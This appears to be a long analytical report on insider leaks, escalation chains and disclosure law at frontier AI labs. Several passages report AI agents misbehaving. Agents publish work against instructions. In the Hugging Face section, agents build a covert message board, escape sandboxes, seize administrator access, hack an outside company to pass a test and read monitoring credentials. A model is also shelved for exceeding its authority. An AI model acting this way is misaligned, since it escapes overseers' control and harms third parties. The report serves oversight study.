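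On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge said that range didn't reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

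Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up incubator) and three related firms. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan.

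### xAI's former engineer

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that when xAI confronted him, he admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI as well.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. In June she dismissed it for good because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Her ruling did not settle whether Li took anything, and no verdict in xAI's case against him appears to have been reported.

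### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling superhuman AI, in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had accused him of leaking.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were badly inadequate, and that he had sent it to some board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for this. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice, that he had first removed anything sensitive, and that the company had objected to a line about planning for very powerful AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had been told that the security memo was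 why he was fired rather than warned again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two accounts conflict over the motive, and an outsider can't settle the question without seeing the document and the company's deliberations. Aschenbrenner may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because he had annoyed its leaders. It would help to know whether colleagues who sent similar documents to outsiders kept their jobs, but OpenAI does not appear to have published this information.

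### Anthropic's two accidents

Anthropic exposed its own secrets twice within a week in March 2026, apparently without any theft. Fortune first reported that a draft announcement of Claude Mythos was in a publicly searchable store of nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft called the model a major advance and warned of its risks for computer security. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the system that manages its website, and closed the store after Fortune got in touch.

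A few days later the company released an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. A security researcher posted about it online, and people copied the code faster than Anthropic could have it removed. The company called the release a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no customer data or passwords. The code did not include any model's weights.

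The draft was mainly an attention hazard, since it showed attackers and rivals what the new model could do before Anthropic had decided how to announce it. The source code was closer to a trade secret. Vetting and two-person approval of access to weights would not have prevented either exposure, though having a second person check each release might have.

| Case | Intent | What got out | How it came to light |
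|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Deliberate, for his own business; intent to help China's government unproven | Thousands of pages on AI chips and data centres | An alert that led nowhere, then a tip and a review of logs |
| Li | Deliberate, according to xAI | Confidential files, according to xAI | The company confronted him, by its account |
| Aschenbrenner | Sought comments on a document he thought harmless, by his account | A document on safety and security planning | A search of his work records, by his account |
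| Anthropic, draft | Accident | Description of an unannounced model | Outsiders found it, and a reporter told the company |
| Anthropic, code | Accident | Source code of a product | A researcher found it and posted about it |

These cases don't show how often insiders steal or leak, because they include only incidents that someone noticed. They do suggest that a lab needs an easy way for other people to warn it. A tip exposed the extent of Ding's copying, and outsiders spotted both of Anthropic's mistakes.

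### "Eyes on everything"

In its scaling policy, Anthropic sets a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. The company would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from the published constitution describing how its models should behave. The policy counts both people and AI systems as insiders.

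This plan applies once AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It is a goal, and Anthropic doesn't say in the policy how much of the system already exists. The company plans to publish the project's status and notable findings in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

A complete record would have made Ding's uploads easier to find, but it would also gather traces of every compartment in one place, so anyone who stole it would have a guide to the whole lab. Using AI to search the record is a problem when the suspect may be an AI, because the two models may share a fault if the company trained them in much the same way. According to the policy, very capable systems might manipulate the evidence people use to judge them.

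Anthropic recommends that controls across the industry bind even the chief executive. This is part of a broader test, under which developers should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not get much help towards a catastrophe. Such an insider might use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product or alter a model without permission. The test would be difficult to meet because a head of security is badly placed to investigate a chief executive who can dismiss them. The board or an outside reviewer would need their own access to the logs.

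### When the insider is an AI agent

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have already disclosed things they shouldn't have. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described an earlier version that put internal technical work on a public web page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. OpenAI has reported that a model designed for long tasks posted to the public code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions prohibited it.

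An AI agent doesn't have human motives for leaking, such as money or resentment over a missed promotion, but it can work all night and may have the same access as the employee who started it. RAND warns of a less visible problem, in which a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase reveals part of a secret project to an employee without clearance. This could happen even at a lab that strictly limits which projects each employee can see, if it gives one assistant access to all of them.

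Limiting access to what a task requires is at least as important for agents as for staff. For models that could plausibly sabotage important work, Anthropic says in its policy that it expects developers to use some combination of compartments, restrictions, code review and monitoring. For example, a lab could let an agent prepare a document in a private workspace but leave publication to a person. An instruction not to publish is weaker protection because it depends on the agent obeying it. The restriction slows the work, though, and saving time is much of the reason for using agents.

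### What monitoring does to a lawful complaint

An employee preparing a safety complaint can look much like a thief. She may open another team's test results, save copies in case someone deletes them, and write to a lawyer or a government office. Software that monitors for unusual behaviour can detect these actions but not her reasons for them.

In the earlier example, the lab had three thieves among 3,000 employees, and its software caught 90% of them. Suppose ten other employees are preparing lawful complaints, and the software flags half of those. Investigators would then find five complainants and about three thieves. Even if the investigators treat all five complainants fairly, managers may learn who is about to accuse them.

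Aschenbrenner said something similar happened to him at OpenAI, where the company questioned him about his views and loyalty, then searched his messages and documents and found the alleged leak. OpenAI denies that his warnings led to his dismissal. But a company that can search everything an employee has written will often find some breach of the rules, and colleagues who hear about it may keep their own worries to themselves, depriving the lab of warnings it needs.

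In its policy, Anthropic promises staff protection from retaliation and a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. But the company also plans to keep a record of AI development, which could help identify who made a report by showing who opened the relevant files the day before. The policy doesn't specify how the company would prevent the record from being used this way.

A lab could require two people to approve any search of a named employee's records and to give a written reason. At least one of them should not report to anyone the employee might accuse. The lab could also log these searches and let a board member read the log. These rules would slow down an urgent investigation, and a thief could exploit them by claiming to be a whistleblower. Investigators can partly test such a claim by looking at what the person copied. Someone reporting a danger usually needs a test result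 and the emails about it, and has little use for the training code.

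## How does a worrying result reach security staff or leadership?

Most researchers who find something alarming need to report a result, such as a test score that looks wrong or an experiment that worked far too well, rather than accuse anyone. *Escalation* means passing a result or concern to people with more authority who can act on it, such as a security team, a safety officer, the chief executive or the board.

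Labs publish most of their rules on escalation in *frontier safety frameworks*, where they set out which dangerous capabilities they test for, what they do when they find them and who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. All three explain who reviews a finished assessment, but they say much less about how an unexpected result gets from a researcher to the people who write the assessment.

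### Anthropic's two signatures

Under the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic's own experts assess its models and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

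Directors who receive the criticism along with the report depend less on managers' summaries, but they normally receive both after the decision. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when a major role in a decision to go ahead is played by a *marginal risk* argument, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose so much. Any company in a race will find this argument convenient, which is a good reason not to leave the final decision to two executives. But someone first has to judge that the argument played a major role, and Anthropic doesn't specify who. It also doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the Officer disagree.

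Reports every three to six months are too slow to cover an unexpected result, so Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose risks well above those of any model it has already publicly analysed. The 30 days start at that determination, so weeks of uncertainty beforehand don't count. The promise covers only the automation of research and sabotage by a model with goals its developers didn't intend, so the deadline doesn't apply if a model that never leaves the company suddenly becomes good at designing biological weapons.

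Staff who report a suspected breach of the policy can choose who receives the report. The options include the Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under the Officer. If the complaint is about the Officer, one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who may well be that other executive's boss. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, and prompt notice of any report the company substantiates that involves a material safety risk.

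### OpenAI's advisers

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people, through an existing route, and *Critical* if it opens a route to such harm that has no precedent.

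Staff compile a model's test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

The group has little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This power is broader than what Anthropic's policy gives its board, but OpenAI sets no deadline for telling directors about a decision, so they may hear of it too late to act. The group can fast-track a report in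 an emergency, but OpenAI doesn't set a time limit for that either.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) outlined another route in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. According to the framework, OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and an incident may come to light through automated monitoring, a user complaint, a call from a regulator or journalist, or "employee escalation". Staff then decide whether the event counts as an incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. OpenAI has not published the plan, so outsiders don't know how severe an incident must be before staff notify the chief executive.

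OpenAI tightened part of this system in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described software that monitors models during training and testing. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting the activity. The teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

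This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Later that month, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promised clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It didn't publish the rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so parts of the reporting chain may change.

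It is also unclear who at OpenAI will assess catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. If the report is right, employees with a worrying result lost the most obvious team to report it to.

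### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's framework defines *critical capability levels* and uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. When a model triggers an alert, staff prepare a response plan for senior bodies to approve. The February 2025 edition gave three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which would act in a given case. In September 2025, DeepMind revised the framework to extend safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

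| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises a result | Experts who assess the models; any employee, for a suspected breach of policy | Staff who test the models; monitoring software; any employee | Staff who run the early-warning tests |
| Who advises | Other staff, and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee | One or more councils |
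| Who can overrule | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise not specified | Board | Not specified |
| Deadline | 30 days to publish an analysis of some internal models | 30 minutes to dismiss the most serious monitoring alerts or pause; none for other decisions | None specified |

### Results that trigger nothing

All three chains start when someone tests a model, compares the result with a threshold and writes a report. This suits a planned product launch, but a researcher may discover something dangerous that has no score to compare with a threshold.

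Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework requires a person who thinks of a cheaper training method to tell anyone, even if the method would double the speed of progress at every lab. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement measure how much a model contributes to research, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research does much the same, so a person's discovery doesn't cross either one.

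OpenAI comes closest to covering an unexpected jump in capability. Its examples of what must be tested include minor updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". However, the requirement applies to deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. In biology, a model rated High can help a novice make a known weapon, while a model rated Critical can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon or can carry out the whole process by itself. A model already rated High could improve a great deal before approaching Critical without requiring a new review.

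None of the three developers appears to have published a rule on what a researcher must do after such a discovery. OpenAI's employees "can raise concerns" about violations of the framework or how the company applies it, and Anthropic's staff can report possible noncompliance. These provisions allow reports but don't require them, and they mainly cover broken rules, while a surprising result may not break any. The new American policy on dangerous biology includes a 24-hour reporting duty, but no published rule sets a similar duty for an AI researcher whose model has just learned to help with a dangerous experiment.

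The labs may have internal instructions that fill this gap. They also have a reason not to require a report of every surprising result, because surprises are common in research. If 2,000 researchers each had one a month, the safety staff would receive about 100 reports every working day. But a lab could practically require a report whenever a result falls in an area it already tracks and exceeds the forecast by a set margin.

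### One bad morning, hour by hour

Suppose a researcher uses eleven lines of code to change how an internal model learns from its mistakes. The model is already at the High level for biology. Its score on a restricted test of troubleshooting work with a dangerous virus then rises from 35% to 80%.

She now has three information hazards. The model's answers are a data hazard, the eleven lines are an idea hazard, and the news that a small change has such a large effect is an attention hazard. The timetable below assumes a company with OpenAI's published rules, which cover emergencies in the most detail of the three sets of rules. All the times are invented.

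| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The researcher pauses her own run | Inference |
| 10:10 | She writes a short note on a restricted system | Inference |
| 10:20 | She phones the project leader and the safety officer on call | OpenAI lists employee escalation as a channel; the choice of people is inference |
| 10:50 | Nobody can show that the score is a mistake, so security staff lock the changed model and stop similar runs | Inference, adapted from the 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts |
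| 11:30 | The safety officer opens an access list with seven names | Inference |
| 14:00 | A colleague repeats the test once and gets nearly the same score | Inference |
| 15:00 | The chair of the Safety Advisory Group starts an urgent review and tells the chief executive | Published rule |
| 18:00 | The head of the board's safety committee receives a one-page notice | Inference; the committee has a published right to information, but no deadline |
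| Next day, 11:00 | The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides | Published rule |
| Next day, 14:00 | The group files the reports, its decision and its reasons | Published rule |
| Within a week | The committee reviews the decision, and the board can reverse it | Published powers; the deadline is inference |

The note should let someone else find and repeat the experiment. It gives the time, the model version, both scores, the file location and the names of anyone who saw the screen. It leaves out the eleven lines and the model's answers, which stay where they are. The researcher doesn't post in the team's chat, even to ask whether anyone has seen something similar.

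The researcher phones both the project leader and the safety officer because each has a weakness. The leader is best placed to spot a mundane explanation for the score, such as test answers that have leaked into the training data, but he also wants the project to succeed. The safety officer has no stake in the project but probably can't tell whether the score is real. If she tells only the leader, he may spend a week looking for a bug before anyone else hears about it.

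Anyone on the team should be able to pause the run, and somebody outside the project should have to approve the restart. If nine out of ten alarms are false and each false alarm stops work for four hours, the lab loses 36 hours of work for every real danger it catches. That loss is trivial for a small experiment but could be very expensive for the company's largest training run, so the lab should decide in advance who can stop a run.

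The seven people on the access list are the researcher, the project leader, the safety officer, a security officer, the colleague who repeats the test, a biologist and the chair of the advisory group. Only the researcher, the project leader and the colleague need to see the eleven lines. The biologist needs some of the model's answers to judge whether they would work in a laboratory. The chief executive and the directors need to know what the model can do and what the company has stopped, but they don't need to know the method.

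The chief executive's decision depends on whether the model has reached the Critical level. If it has, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the model is still at the High level, development can continue under the existing security controls. A score of 80% on a troubleshooting test isn't enough to determine the level, because it doesn't show whether an expert could use the model to create a new kind of weapon. The group can ask for deeper testing, and the run should stay paused until the results come back. The record should include any dissent and a date for reviewing the decision.

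At Anthropic, the researcher would probably contact the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development decisions. But Anthropic's policy doesn't set out a fast track, and the 30-day deadline wouldn't apply because the danger is biological and the model is internal. Google DeepMind's published framework names some councils but doesn't say how she could contact them.

### The letter of November 2023

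On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Altman returned within days of his dismissal. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it didn't respond. One of the two people described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. Some staff reportedly linked the warning to a project called Q*, a model that could solve school-level mathematics problems.

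The Verge published a conflicting account the same day. Its unnamed source said the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and research progress played no part in the dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true if, for example, someone wrote a letter that never reached the directors, or it reached them but didn't describe a breakthrough. Nobody has published such a letter, so outsiders can't confirm that it existed.

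If the researchers did write to the board, they bypassed every manager in between. OpenAI had not yet published a framework showing them any other route, and released its first one the following month. Going straight to the directors makes sense when employees distrust the chief executive, but part-time directors may have no way to check a technical claim and may be badly informed in general. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter.

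### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The evidence about how warnings moved through OpenAI in 2026 is much better, although most of it comes from the company. OpenAI was testing models in *sandboxes*, isolated computers meant to keep the models off the internet. The models, running as agents, could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. They found that they could also leave notes for one another there, and then that they could reach the internet through it.

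Between 11 and 13 July, agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which models attack software, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. The chronology below combines OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, in which the programmer Simon Willison published notes from a conference talk by the company.

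| 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response on record |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests |
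| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Investigated and began stopping tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials that OpenAI was asking it to cancel | Realised that its own agents were the attackers |

When the agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody at OpenAI had known about the message board for more than six weeks, and on-call staff had known for two weeks. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. The early sightings also mattered for training, because the agents that rebuilt the board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use. If OpenAI had stopped that training in May, the model might not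 have learned the habit of using one.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand than the silence in May. ExploitGym is a test in which models attack software, so an alert about an attack would have looked fairly normal to the people on call. They correctly identified where the activity came from and may have thought that explained it. It would have been better to ask whether the agents were attacking only the targets the test had given them.

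OpenAI's new 30-minute rule might have changed that decision. If the software had given the June alert the highest priority, responders would have had to pause the test, because the alert was genuine and they couldn't have dismissed it as a false positive. The rule would not have helped with the May warning, because people noticed it. That warning would have needed the promised guidance on when employees must escalate.

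OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alarm system can also become a target. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents later read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. That is one reason for the researcher in the invented case to use the telephone.

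OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public on 21 July. It is less clear when the board heard. In its first public statement, OpenAI said it would go over the incident with the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its internal review. Three days later, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), it said the committee was already overseeing the review. Neither statement gives the date a director first learned of the break-in or of the compromise in early July.

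Outsiders have not examined why the early warnings stalled. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. All the missed warnings came before that period, and OpenAI is reviewing them itself. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

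### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, a different result reached OpenAI's leadership within days. The company was testing how well Astra, a model it planned to release, could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the results came in over a few days. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it told the public the next day.

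OpenAI had designed its chain for this kind of case, in which a planned test of a named model produced a result close to a written threshold and people were waiting for it. By contrast, the agents' message board had appeared as a side effect of tests and training meant to measure or improve something else. The intense scrutiny OpenAI was under by August may have sped things up as much as the procedure did.

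OpenAI applied the next step of its framework less literally. The framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was running under stricter security, while many other tasks remained paused. This may comply with the framework, since OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level and had introduced new safeguards. But the company itself decided whether those safeguards were adequate, and it didn't publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

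Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for public release in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The worrying result evidently reached someone with the power to cancel a launch, who used that power at a real commercial cost.

The test result doesn't clearly match any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Exceeding one's authority isn't one of the three tracked capabilities, although OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models once a model reaches certain levels. Someone may therefore have escalated the result without a formal trigger, or the advisory group may have treated it as evidence that the safeguards were too weak. It is unclear from the press account who first raised the concern, what the group advised,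 whether Altman made the decision himself or when the board heard about it.

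## What must outsiders be told, and what may employees tell them?

Outsiders learned from a newspaper why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No law clearly obliged the company to tell them, because new frontier AI laws mostly require a report when a company releases a model or when a model causes serious harm.

### California's definition of an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

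Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. Theft of a model's weights counts if it results in death or injury, and so does "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Harm from a *catastrophic risk* also counts, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The one category that does not require harm is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

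An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists late amendments that limited some types of reportable incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The narrower definition matters more, because if a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until it had hurt someone.

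A capability advance is not an incident either, but the state may learn of one through risk summaries. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the office must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". But a developer can set "another reasonable schedule", and it summarises only the assessments it has made. If a model's score on a virus test more than doubled the day after the developer sent a summary, the state might not learn of it for three months.

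The public has to wait until release, when a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could therefore later compare the original with the stated reason and check whether the company had passed off a trade secret as a danger. A developer can often stay silent about an internal model, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

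### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025 closely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the deadline runs from that determination, a company could still spend weeks deciding whether an incident has occurred.

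Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

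Two of the European duties apply even if nothing has gone wrong. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes is met when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories of the code also give the AI Office a report on each model, which must cover how they use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes this requirement and points out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about a model used internally. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.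 A lab could therefore argue that its best research model falls outside the Act until it goes on sale in Europe.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast | A capability advance without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only through the periodic summaries of internal risk, or at release |
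| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code | A serious incident | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the code | Partly, through notice of large models and reports on models for the EU market |

None of these laws requires a lab to report a training method that uses less computing. Such a method could even exempt a model from some of the duties, because the laws measure a model's size by the computing used to train it. A model that took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train would be over California's threshold. If the lab found a way to halve that, it could train an equally capable model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and stay below the threshold.

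### What Anthropic promises to publish

Anthropic has promised more than the law requires. It says it will publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, which is sooner than California's quarterly summaries would arrive, and anyone can read the analysis. But the promise does not cover biological weapons, and Anthropic can change it. The company revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. It also addresses California's definitions in separate documents, so breaking the 30-day promise would not necessarily break the law.

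Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one example of such a disclosure. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. The model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic admitted that it was less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Rivals learned that Anthropic was ahead of its public products, but not how it had got there. It was probably more important that regulators learned the company's tests were becoming less able to measure progress.

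Anthropic says its published list of grounds for redaction, which includes trade secrets and public safety, isn't complete. It will acknowledge every redaction in the public report and aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many of the reasons will be very general.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is that heavily redacted, so the executives can't block a review by disagreeing. They have more control over the first condition, because the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A model that could design a new pathogen but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers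 would not trigger the requirement, though the Trust can ask for an outside review of any report.

The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may hold back only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and it may not remove a passage merely because it is sensitive. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can't reveal confidential details but can publish criticism, including an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. Outside review is a good answer to the suspicion that a lab is citing danger as an excuse, because someone who has seen the deleted passages can judge the redactions publicly. Its main weakness is that it normally comes after the executives have decided, though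 Anthropic says it may later require the review to come first.

### Telling other labs

Some results matter most to a lab's competitors. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards, for example, may also work on other labs' models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon and Meta had joined the forum by then, but xAI had not.

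Sharing through the Forum is coordinated disclosure among companies that each have something to fix. It suits ways around a safeguard very well, but capability advances less well. If a company warns that a new training method has made a model dangerously good at biology, its rivals also learn that the method works, and no one can expect a company to reveal that under a voluntary agreement. Companies also have to be careful about antitrust law when they exchange commercial information. Outsiders see little of what passes through the Forum, so they can't tell how often a member has given up an advantage by sharing something.

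### A government that was told early

Governments may also learn of a capability in confidence and then want a say in what happens to it. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House had already previewed the model, and the source said it stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

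OpenAI agreed, and confirmed the limited release the next day. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from businesses and from people defending computer networks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes the remark and reports that OpenAI gave the authorities details of its partners but did not name them publicly.

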